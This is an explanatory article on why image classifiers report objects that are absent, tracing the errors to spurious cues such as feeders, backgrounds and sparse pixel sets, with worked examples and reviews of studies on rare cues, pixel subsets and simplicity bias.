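# False positives in image classifiers caused by small spurious cues

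## What is a false positive caused by a spurious cue?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "hummingbird", "bee" or "fountain". It makes a false positive when it reports an object that the picture does not contain. In one well-documented case, the picture shows a sugar-water feeder for hummingbirds but no bird, and the classifier answers "hummingbird". *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) collects photographs like this one, keeping only those to which four classifiers of different designs all gave the same wrong answer. The collection therefore shows that the error happens with real photographs and in more than one network, but it can't be used to estimate how often the error happens.

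A spurious cue is a pattern that often accompanies an object in the training pictures without being part of it, and that the classifier has come to use to recognize the object. For example, people like to photograph hummingbirds at feeders, so about 15% of the hummingbird pictures used to train the classifiers show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. As a result, a feeder alone is enough to make the classifiers label a picture as a hummingbird.

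### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so an image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A neural network passes these through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns such as fur or wheels. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call the numbers in the last layer before the class scores "neural features". The network they studied, a version of the common ResNet-50 design, has 2,048 of them. Each one roughly measures how strongly some pattern is present in the image, though a person could not name some of these patterns.

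The final step is simple arithmetic. For each class k, the network multiplies the value of every feature, φ_j(x), by a weight, w_kj, adds up the products and adds a constant, b_k:

f_k(x) = Σ_j w_kj · φ_j(x) + b_k

The result is the logit of the class, its raw score. A positive weight makes the feature count in favour of the class, and a negative weight makes it count against. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total over all classes:

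p_k = e^(f_k) / Σ_m e^(f_m)

The probabilities are all positive and add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer, and researchers usually call that probability its confidence.

Engineers start with random weights, feed in labelled images, and measure how far the probability of the labelled class falls short of one. Gradient descent then slightly adjusts every weight, including those that compute the features, to reduce the shortfall, and the process repeats many times. The label "hummingbird" applies to the whole picture and doesn't indicate which pixels belong to the bird and which to the feeder. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues pointed out that frequent background elements can become associated with a class in this way. Their examples include feeders for hummingbirds, snow for shovels, and dumpsters for garbage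 trucks.

Much of this research uses two collections of labelled images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and each photograph has a single label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists 1,281,167 training photographs from Flickr and search engines, plus 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 is much smaller. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) lists 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as "airplane" and "frog", with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

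### How one feature can decide the result

Take an invented classifier with three classes and four features. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), the constants are zero, and training has produced these weights:

| Feature | Hummingbird | Bee | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long thin beak | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Iridescent feathers | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Striped, furry body | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Red plastic feeder | 4 | 1 | 1 |

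Adding up the weights of whatever features a photograph contains gives the logits, and softmax gives the probabilities:

| Photograph | Logits (hummingbird, bee, vase) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird, no feeder | 5, −1, 0 | 99.1%, 0.2%, 0.7% |
| Feeder, no bird | 4, 1, 1 | 90.9%, 4.5%, 4.5% |
| Bee, no feeder | 0, 2, 0 | 10.7%, 78.7%, 10.7% |
| Bee on a feeder | 4, 3, 1 | 70.5%, 26.0%, 3.5% |

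This classifier recognises hummingbirds well, even without a feeder. Yet the feeder's weight of 4 raises the probability of "hummingbird" to 91% in a picture with no bird. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The feeder adds 4 to the logit for "hummingbird" and 1 to the logit for "bee", so it multiplies the odds of "hummingbird" against "bee" by e³, or about 20. This can turn a correct answer of "bee" into "hummingbird". The same error occurs in real networks. The pictures that Neuhaus and colleagues collected include bees on feeders that are classified as "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

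Softmax also contributes to these false positives because it always divides the full 100% probability among the listed classes. The standard ImageNet list has no class for bird feeders, so a classifier that uses it has no correct answer for a photograph of a feeder alone. The best it can do is spread its probability thinly across the classes.

### Correlated features, spurious cues and harmful cues

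Singla and Feizi distinguish core features from spurious ones. A core feature is always part of the object's definition, such as a hummingbird's beak. A spurious feature tends to appear with the object but is not part of it, such as fingers in images of the class "band aid".

Neuhaus and colleagues add a more formal account using sets. Let C_k be the set of all images that contain an object of class k, and S the set of all images that contain some feature s, such as a feeder. The feature is correlated with the class if some images contain both (C_k ∩ S is not empty) and some contain the feature without the object (S \ C_k is not empty). One image of each kind would satisfy this definition, so it also needs the condition, which they give in their explanation, that the two frequently occur together. A correlated feature becomes a spurious cue when a classifier learns it as a feature of the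 class. It becomes a harmful cue when it is enough to trigger the prediction without an object of the class in the image. The same feeder may therefore be harmful in one network and innocuous in another, even though its correlation with the class depends only on the images. The images in S \ C_k, which show the cue but not the object, are cue-only images, and they provide the direct test for harm.

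Harmful cues cause errors in two situations. Neuhaus and colleagues call the error on the feeder without a bird a "spurious class extension", because the classifier predicts the class on S as well as on C_k, so the class in effect includes feeders. This kind of error can leave test accuracy unchanged. A "spurious shared feature" involves two classes. Jets of water appear in training pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier associates the jet with "fireboat" and gives that label to many photographs of fountains. These are images in C_l ∩ S, where l is the class "fountain". Because a correct label exists and the classifier misses it, the error can show up in an ordinary accuracy test.

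The two situations can also overlap. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and flowers appear in pictures of both bees and hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues use this to explain why bees on feeders are classified as hummingbirds even though the bees are plainly visible.

In all of these cases, the classifier may still have learned to recognize the object. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated a more extreme outcome with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned where the shapes were and nothing useful about the shapes themselves.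 A classifier that recognizes hummingbirds but also responds to feeders has a milder fault that is easier to overlook.

Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge that spurious features are hard to define properly. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, but machine learning researchers seldom use the word that way. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 papers in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (2024; journal version 2026) and found causal definitions in only 12. More often, researchers called a correlation spurious because it fails to hold on new data (44% of papers) or is irrelevant to the task (36%). Others cited social or ethical harm (about 28%), which is not the sense of "harmful" used for cues above, or said that a person would not use the correlation (18%). The categories overlap.

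Bell and Wang also argue that relevance depends on the list of classes. One ImageNet picture labeled "tench", a kind of fish, shows a person holding up a catch. The list has no class for "angler" or "person", so the person counts as background. If it had such a class, the same pixels would be core features. This is a fair point, but the classifier is still wrong in the feeder case because the picture contains no hummingbird.

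### People use context too

Human vision also relies on surroundings. Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021), in *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, briefly showed volunteers an object on top of a photograph of a scene and asked them to name it. Volunteers were more accurate when the object suited the scene, such as perfume in a bathroom, than when it did not, such as a pinecone in a bathroom. Compared with a scrambled background, unsuitable scenes lowered accuracy, while suitable ones brought no significant gain. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, found a similar asymmetry with a finer measure, in which participants reproduced the state of an object, such as how far a laptop was open. Unsuitable scenes increased errors only very slightly, and the type of scene explained about 0.2% of the variation. Every trial in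 both studies contained an object, so the experiments leave open whether a suitable scene can lead people to report an object that is missing.

Using a cue is not in itself an error. In a blurred photograph, a feeder is decent evidence of a hummingbird for both people and networks. The problem arises when a network gives the cue too much weight. Geirhos and colleagues note that people's judgements suffer much less than a network's when the usual context is missing, and they describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, or that label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

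The problem persists in more recent tests. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, filled the holes with plausible background, and pasted the objects back at reduced sizes, either onto their own background or onto a random one. The background affected accuracy more when the object was smaller. When the object filled a quarter of the image, a standard ResNet-50 named it correctly 66% of the time on its own background and 47% on a random one. When it filled a sixteenth, the figures were 39% and 9%. Pasted rectangles look artificial and small objects are harder to recognise, but at any given size both problems apply to both backgrounds. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, pre-trained on images and captions, scored 45% and 7% at the smallest size.

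### Three kinds of input that produce false positives

Researchers have produced false positives with three different kinds of image. All three can be called adversarial examples in the broad sense of inputs made or chosen so that a model gets them wrong.

In the best-known kind of false positive caused by a spurious cue, an optimisation procedure changes the pixels of a correctly labelled photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier then gives a completely different label. In one early case, it labelled a picture that still looked like a lion as "library".

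Pictures of the second kind don't resemble any recognisable object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated such "fooling images" for AlexNet, an influential early network trained on ImageNet. Their evolutionary algorithm made random changes to images and, for each class, kept the image that had received the highest confidence. One version altered pixels independently and produced images resembling television static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although for 45 classes it found static that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence. The other version produced regular patterns, with symmetry and repetition, and reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. People who did not know the intended class would not have recognised these images either.

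Each pattern had features associated with its label. The image for "baseball" had red stitching on white, the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons, and the one for "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by the way classifiers learn. A classifier estimates the probability of a label given an image, which requires only features that separate one class from the others. It does not estimate how probable the image itself is, so it cannot discount a picture unlike anything in its training data. The evolutionary algorithm therefore had to produce only the distinguishing features and could leave out the rest of the object. Blue water is not part of a starfish, so the starfish image suggests that synthetic images can cause false positives through the same sort of cue as the bird feeder.

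Retraining with fooling images as an extra class helped an ImageNet network but not a smaller network that classifies handwritten digits. For ImageNet, the median confidence reached by a new round of evolution fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. For the digit network, even after 15 rounds of retraining, evolution still produced unrecognisable images that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

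The remaining kind of picture is an ordinary, unaltered photograph that shows the cue but not the object. These photographs are the main concern here, and altered and synthetic images are included for what they show about the same learned features. Hendrycks and colleagues helped connect the subjects by searching for unmodified photographs that behave like adversarial examples. For dragonflies, for example, they started with 81,413 pictures, discarded those that ResNet-50 networks classified correctly, reduced the number of repetitive mistakes, and picked 80 clear pictures by hand. The full set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs in 200 classes. They estimated human accuracy on it at roughly 90%, whereas DenseNet-121, a network not used in the selection, scored around 2%.

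The researchers attribute those failures to over-reliance on colour and texture as well as to spurious cues, and every photograph in the set contains an object from the class list. A companion set, ImageNet-O, is closer to the feeder case because its 2,000 photographs show things outside the 1,000 classes. A ResNet-50 still assigned each of them to one of those classes with high confidence.

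## How small and how rare can a cue be?

The hummingbird feeder is an easy cue to learn because it fills a visible part of the picture and appears in a large share of the training photographs for its class. Classifiers can also learn cues from a handful of training images, and they can make high-confidence predictions from a few dozen pixels. Evidence on rare cues is easier to interpret than evidence on small ones, because the experimenters planted most of the rare cues and knew what they were.

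### Cues learned from a few images

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how many examples a network needs to learn a spurious cue. They added artificial cues to CIFAR-10, MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (60,000 of clothing). In each collection they chose a target class, such as "airplane", and added the same pattern to n of its training images, picked at random. They varied n from 0 to 5,000, or to 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Of the seven patterns, three were small marks, three were random noise covering the whole image at different strengths, and one resembled a handwritten 1, to test whether a network would learn it as a sign of 0. They trained five networks for each setting, using a small ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a simpler, fully connected network for the other two collections.

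They measured the result with a "spurious score". Let f_c(x) be the probability that the network gives the target class c for a test image x, and let x + s be the same image with the pattern added. The score is the share of test images for which

f_c(x + s) − f_c(x) > ε

where ε is one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 here. Suppose a picture of a frog gets 2% for "airplane", and 15% with the pattern added. The rise of 13 points counts towards the score even if the network still answers "frog". The score can therefore detect a cue that is too weak to cause false positives.

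With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly when the number of marked images increased from zero to three, in all six combinations of dataset and target class. Yang and colleagues conclude that one to three images out of 50,000 or more can be enough for a network to learn the pattern. The CIFAR-10 networks learned it even though training randomly shifted and mirrored each image, which moved the pattern around.

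The noise patterns generally scored higher than the compact marks, but they also changed the images more. On CIFAR-10, the strongest noise moved an image by an average distance of 23.2 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), against 4.3 for the strongest compact mark. Across the patterns, this distance had a correlation of 0.98 with the average score, so the experiment can't show whether networks learn the noise more easily because it is spread out or because it is stronger. Results also differed by type of network. Fully connected networks learned the strongest compact mark from fewer than 100 images, and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, needed slightly more. ResNets and VGG16, an older convolutional design, did not learn it, but Yang and colleagues tested those on CIFAR-10 and the simpler networks on the other collections.

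An ordinary accuracy test would have missed all this, because accuracy on unmarked test images varied little across the networks: 97.6% to 98.3% on MNIST, 85.9% to 90.3% on Fashion-MNIST, and 87.6% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues also added the pattern to every test image outside the target class. Strong noise lowered accuracy on these images even for networks that had never trained on it, and accuracy began to fall further at about 10 to 100 marked training images (about 0.02% to 0.2% of the data). Errors therefore seem to require more marked training images than a measurable rise in the score does.

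A planted pattern is identical in every image, but a real object such as a feeder looks different in each photograph. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a second test with NICO++, a collection of photographs labelled by object and context. It had 55,838 training images, 60 object classes and six contexts, including autumn, dim light and grass. They removed every training image with one context, such as autumn, and then put back a few that all showed the same object, such as an airplane. They trained a ResNet-50 on the remaining images and counted its false positives, which in this example were unaltered autumn photographs of other objects that it labelled "airplane". Putting back ten images, less than 0.02% of the training set, caused a statistically significant increase in false positives in five of nine trials. In the trials with dim light and grass, 100 images were always enough.

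This is the best evidence that natural cues can be rare, but the study's design made the cue easier to learn. Every autumn picture left in the training set showed the same object, so the data contained no counterexamples to the association. In an ordinary collection, autumn pictures would also show other objects, such as bears and bicycles.

### The pink background

Yang and colleagues motivate their work with a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background. In their account, a classifier trained on it became more likely to answer "Tony Blair" for any image with a pink background. The original source, Leino and Fredrikson's *Stolen Memories* (2019), shows something narrower. They trained a network on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of face photographs, and mapped which regions most influenced the answer "Tony Blair". The most influential region was the face in three test photographs,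 but the background in the training photograph with the pink background. This shows a network using a background that may be unique to one training image. It does not show a false positive, because the illustration includes no pink-background photographs of other people.

Leino and Fredrikson studied a privacy risk. If a network relies on an oddity of one training picture, an attacker may be able to infer that the picture was in the training set. Yang and colleagues found that when few images were marked, such attacks were generally more accurate on those images than on others.

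### Which changes to training helped

Yang and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to look for remedies. It has two classes and a linear classifier trained by least squares. A core feature c separates the classes, and a share γ of the target class also carries a pattern s. The variances σ_c² and σ_s² describe the random noise in each. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, has strength λ. When γ is close to zero, their equations imply that adding the pattern shifts the classifier's output by about

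(γ/2) · ‖s‖² / (σ_s² + λ) · (σ_c² + λ) / (σ_c² + λ + ‖c‖²)

where ‖s‖ and ‖c‖ are the lengths of the two features as vectors. If the pattern is strong and varies little, the middle factor is large, and the output shifts sharply as soon as γ rises above zero. Adding random noise to the training images increases σ_s², and weight decay increases λ. Both shrink the middle factor. The last factor grows, but never exceeds one.

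At suitable strengths, both remedies also lowered the spurious score in real networks and raised accuracy on marked test images, with little loss of ordinary accuracy, though neither fully prevented the network from learning the pattern. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, did not help without reducing accuracy. Removing the marked images after training barely changed the spurious scores. Yang and colleagues tried this by continuing training for 70 more passes through the data without those images, and separately by using a mathematical approximation to estimate what the network would have been like if it had never trained on them.

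Linear theory may not predict how weight decay affects a network, so the effect has to be measured in each kind of network. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) compares a linear analysis with two-layer networks trained on coloured digits and on CIFAR-10 pictures of boats and trucks. With almost no weight decay, the networks retained significant spurious correlations, in sharp contrast to the linear result.

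### Confident answers from a few pixels

A cue can also be small in area. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the fewest pixels that would keep a network confident in its answer. They call such a set a "sufficient input subset". Formally, it is a minimal set of pixels S for which f_c(x_S) ≥ τ, where x_S is the image with every other pixel blanked, c is the class the network originally predicted and τ is a chosen confidence level. The search works backwards:

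1. Blank each pixel in turn, by setting it to the average value for the whole collection, and record the network's confidence.
2. Permanently blank the pixel whose loss reduces the confidence least.
3. Repeat with the remaining pixels until the whole image is blank.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the confidence reaches τ.

This takes about 525,000 runs of the network for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels, and would take about four billion for an ImageNet image of 299 × 299 pixels. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore used gradients to estimate which pixels mattered least, and blanked those pixels 100 at a time.

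On CIFAR-10, three networks (ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16) needed on average only 2.2% to 2.5% of an image's pixels, or about 22 to 26 pixels, to reach 99% confidence. These averages cover only images that the networks had already classified with at least 99% confidence, which were 78% to 90% of the test set. The pixel subsets looked like scattered dots. A network trained on adversarial examples also gave confident answers from sparse pixels.

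Carter and colleagues then kept only the last 5% of pixels left by their search, about 51, in every test image. ResNet18 scored 94.8% on these pixels and 95.2% on full images. When the 51 pixels were chosen at random, it scored 10%, the level of chance. The first two scores are close partly because the search is designed to preserve the network's original answer, right or wrong. Still, its success on almost every image is striking.

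Four people who classified 100 partly blanked images did much worse than the networks. Their accuracy averaged 19.2% when 5% of the pixels remained, 40.0% when 30% remained and 68.2% when half remained, compared with about 94% for people on complete images. These scores show that the remaining pixels mean little to a person. They are not a fair comparison between people and networks, because the participants had no training pictures to learn from and the pixel subsets were chosen to suit the networks.

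On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. The share varied by class, from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40% for "English foxhound". For a pizza, these pixels were mostly on the table and the rim of the plate. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Across 1,000 images, they clustered along the image borders, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

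The border result may depend partly on the search method. When Carter and colleagues ran the gradient version on CIFAR-10, it also favoured the edges, but the slower search on ResNet18 did not. On ResNet20, the slower search selected pixels mostly along the bottom border, but the selection shifted towards the centre when the researchers broke ties at random. Every subset was sufficient for its network, but an image can have several such subsets, and the search method influences which one it finds.

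None of these inputs is an ordinary photograph, and a picture with 97% of its pixels blanked is unlike anything in the training data. A real photograph of bamboo without a panda would include the other pixels, which might lower the score for "giant panda". The subsets suggest possible harmful cues, but confirming them requires photographs that contain the cue without the object.

### Do the subsets contain a real signal?

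Carter and colleagues argue that the pixels in these subsets carry valid statistical patterns that generalise to new images, and that the subsets are not just a product of overconfident networks. Networks trained from scratch on only the 5% pixel subsets of CIFAR-10 images reached 92.5% to 95.0% accuracy on the matching subsets of the test images. With random 5% subsets, new networks reached only 50% to 54%. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 71.4% after training on 10% subsets, compared with 77.2% for the standard version on full images.

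However, the choice of pixels can itself give away the answer. The search uses a trained network to decide which pixels to keep, and the positions of those pixels may reveal which class that network predicted. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this problem for experiments that blank pixels and retrain. They imagine a task of telling whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. If a method always blanks the object, a new network can read the answer from the position of the gap. In general, for a class C, a mask M and a masked image x′,

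I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term on the right is the information in the pixel values, which the experimenter wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third offsets it, but falls to zero if the mask can be worked out from the image, as it can when every blanked pixel has a reserved value. Carter and colleagues set all blanked pixels to zero, so a network could recover the mask almost perfectly.

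Their own results suggest that such a leak occurred. They also trained each type of network on subsets that had come from the other types, with these results for CIFAR-10:

| Network trained | Full images | ResNet20's pixels | ResNet18's pixels | VGG16's pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.1% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.6% |

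Accuracy depends mainly on which network selected the pixels. ResNet20 was more accurate on the 5% of each image that ResNet18 selected than on the whole image. This would make sense if the selected pixels encode ResNet18's answers, which are right about 95% of the time, and not just evidence about the object. Carter and colleagues interpret the same figures as evidence that the patterns are valid for any type of network.

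Networks trained on a random 10% of each ImageNet image's pixels still reached 64.5% accuracy, only seven points below the 71.4% reached with selected pixels. A random tenth of a large photograph preserves a good deal of the scene, so much of the 71.4% may not depend on unusual cues.

Later work treats the leak as an established problem. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes retrained networks as exploiting a spurious correlation between the mask and the label. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still includes a test that Rong and colleagues designed to reduce the leak by filling the gaps with noisy estimates from neighbouring pixels. The leak does not affect the original finding that networks trained on full images stay confident with 2% of the pixels, because those networks could not have learned to link masks to labels during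 training.

### Why the subsets fail to transfer

Networks usually misclassified pixel subsets chosen using a different network. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, scored 25.8% on them, while a ResNet20 scored 29.2% and a VGG16 scored 27.5%. All four networks performed well on full images.

The failure of these subsets to work for other networks suggests that the images contain many alternative patterns that separate the ten classes, and that chance in training helps determine which ones a network uses. If only one set of patterns could separate the classes, every accurate network would have to use it, and a subset that contained enough of it for one network should also work for the others. Carter and colleagues describe the task as "highly underdetermined" because of these alternatives.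 If they are right, a cue found in one network may not be harmful in another.

But the search itself could also cause low transfer scores. It tries hundreds of thousands of combinations and keeps whatever works on one network, including accidental reactions to isolated dots on a blank background. The low scores therefore reflect both real differences in cues and quirks that would never matter in a photograph.

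Coarser regions help separate the two. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided each of 5,000 ImageNet pictures into 49 patches and blurred the patches they removed, partly to avoid such quirks. They searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of a network's original confidence. On average, they found 7 to 13 different sets per image, each with 5.5 to 8.8 patches. Even a single network could therefore reach the same answer in several ways, which supports the idea of alternative patterns. Standard vision transformers tended to need more patches than recent convolutional networks, and their confidence fell more gradually as patches were removed.

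Jiang and colleagues also used heat maps from one network to decide which image regions to reveal to another. On a scale where a blurred image scores 0 and the full image 1, newer networks averaged around 0.8 on each other's regions. Older networks did notably worse on regions chosen by ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that borrows from transformers. These scores can't be compared with Carter's percentages, but networks clearly overlap more in the regions they rely on than in the single pixels.

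*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) is the closest recent extension. It tested 15 ImageNet models, including vision transformers with up to about a billion weights, on 1,000 images. Each set of pixels only had to preserve the model's top answer, at any confidence. The average set covered between 5% of the image for one ConvNeXt model and 25% for an Inception model, with standard vision transformers at 10% to 16%. Some of the largest and most accurate models needed the fewest pixels, so better accuracy has not eliminated this behaviour. The sets also differed between models. On a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets), the best models of each type overlapped by 0.14 to 0.30.

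A small set may include core features, such as part of a peacock, so it need not be spurious. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier tests in which sets from the same search tool nearly always lay inside or overlapped the region that people had marked as relevant. The two studies also disagree about how set size relates to errors. Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified images and took this as a sign that sparse cues cause mistakes, whereas Kelly and colleagues found sets larger by about 2.6% of the image area. The studies' different confidence requirements may explain the disagreement, but for now the size of a set doesn't reliably indicate an error.

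Carter and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to average several networks, which should help if each relies on different patterns, because the average is confident only when several respond. An average of five ResNet18s reached 96.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about a point above a single one, and needed larger subsets. The second was input dropout, which blanks a random 20% of pixels in every image during training and testing. It also enlarged the subsets, and accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points on ordinary test images but rose by 5 to 6 points on images with added noise, blur and other damage. The researchers treated larger subsets as a sign of improvement because people found them easier to recognise, but they did not check whether either remedy reduced false positives on cue-only photographs.

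## Why does training give such cues so much weight?

A classifier's loss depends only on its training images. If every training image with a feeder also shows a hummingbird, the classifier can treat the feeder as evidence of the bird without increasing its loss. Only an image of a feeder without a bird would make this increase the loss. The lack of such images explains why training doesn't correct a high weight on the feeder, but not how the weight became high, because the bird is usually visible too and the classifier could have relied on it alone.

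### A worked example

Take an invented classifier with two inputs. The first, o, measures how clearly the object is visible, from 0 to 1. The second, c, is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is not. The classifier reports the object when this score is above zero:

score = w_o · o + w_c · c + b

The training set has ordinary pictures of the object (o = 1, c = 0), pictures with neither object nor cue (o = 0, c = 0), and pictures with a faint object and a strong cue (o = 0.2, c = 1), such as a small, blurred hummingbird next to a large feeder.

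Suppose the score must be at least +1 for pictures with the object and at most −1 for those without. Many combinations of weights achieve this, so we choose the one with the smallest w_o² + w_c². The empty picture requires b to be at most −1, and a lower value would require larger weights, so b = −1. The ordinary picture then requires w_o = 2. In the faint picture, the object contributes only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 of the 2 points needed, so the cue must supply the other 1.6. A picture of the cue alone therefore scores 1.6 − 1 = +0.6, a false positive.

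The same data also allow a classifier that ignores the cue, but it needs w_o = 10 to recognise the faint object. Its squared weights add up to 100, against 6.56 for the classifier that uses the cue. Changing the training pictures changes the result:

| Training pictures | w_o | w_c | b | Score of the cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object faint beside the cue | 2 | 1.6 | −1 | +0.6 |
| Object fully visible beside the cue | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
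| Object faint beside the cue, plus cue-only negatives | 10 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In general, if the object has visibility v beside the cue, the cue alone scores 1 − 2v, so the false positive appears whenever v is below one half. The number of pictures of each kind doesn't affect the weights, so a single faint picture would produce the same ones. That fits the finding that networks can learn a cue from one to three images.

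Adding counterexamples stops the classifier from relying on the cue, but makes it more sensitive to anything that faintly resembles the object. With w_o = 10, it reports the object in any picture where o exceeds 0.1, whereas the threshold for cue-free pictures was previously 0.5.

### Why gradient descent tends towards small weights

Weight decay favours small weights by design. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent has a similar tendency without it. Their main theorem covers linear classifiers on data that a linear boundary can separate. The loss for one image is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the score, with its sign reversed for negative images. This loss keeps falling as m grows but never reaches zero, so the weights grow without limit and only their proportions converge.

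An image's effect on the weights shrinks roughly as e^(−m), so an image with a margin of 5 has about 20 times the effect of one with a margin of 8. Late in training, the images with the smallest margins cause most of the change in the weights, and gradient descent keeps raising those margins. The proportions of the weights approach those of the max-margin solution, which is the smallest weights that give every image a margin of at least 1. Soudry and colleagues also count b among the weights to keep small, but this doesn't change the worked example.

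The weights approach the max-margin proportions slowly. After t steps, the loss has fallen in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from those proportions typically falls only as 1/log t. The result is also specific to gradient descent, and Adam, a popular alternative, tends toward a different solution.

Because of this slowness, the number of images still matters. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyses a small dataset with a core feature that always matches the label and a cue that matches it in a share p of the examples. Each takes the value +1 or −1, and all four combinations occur. The max-margin solution gives the cue zero weight. But in the first training step every example contributes equally to the update, so the cue's weight rises by 2p − 1 times as much as the core feature's, or 0.9 times as much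 if the cue matches the label 95% of the time. Later steps can reverse this only slowly, because by then the gradients are small.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested for this effect in neural networks by duplicating the training images in which the cue matched the label until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicating images doesn't change the max-margin solution, but the networks still became more vulnerable to changes in the cue. They call this a "statistical skew". The worked example illustrates what they call a "geometric skew", in which images with a helpful cue are harder than the rest to classify by the core feature alone.

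They also calculated the size of the geometric effect for a group of simple linear tasks. For a classifier that uses only core features, let r be the size of the weights needed to classify just the images where the cue misleads, divided by the size needed to classify all images. Training gives the cue a weight between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. This weight is zero if r is 1, but at least 0.8 if r is 0.01, which is enough for a reversed cue to overturn a typical correct answer.

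### Simplicity bias

Unlike the classifier in the worked example, which is given its features, a real network has to learn them from pixels. Some features are easier to learn than others.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible with that feature alone. One piece is enough if positives lie above zero and negatives below, but the boundary needs four if the two classes alternate in five bands. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to favour features that need fewer pieces.

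Researchers trained networks on datasets with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. After training, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples to break its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex features, and reached perfect accuracy with them when the simple one was absent.

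The researchers repeated the test with images that joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. Four standard networks, including a ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features are more accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted only 95% of labels, while each complex feature predicted all of them. Networks of six sizes relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 94% to 95% on new data. Averaging several networks improved results somewhat, but the average still didn't use the complex features. The networks in Carter and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, relied on different pixels depending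 on their random starting weights. Both results make sense if networks rely on the same feature when it is far simpler than the rest, and chance determines which features they use when many are about equally simple.

These datasets are constructed, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that their findings extend to ordinary photographs. The conjecture requires spurious cues to be simpler than core features, which they assume but did not measure. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such studies use artificial images because features have no general, rigorous definition and are easier to specify in artificial images.

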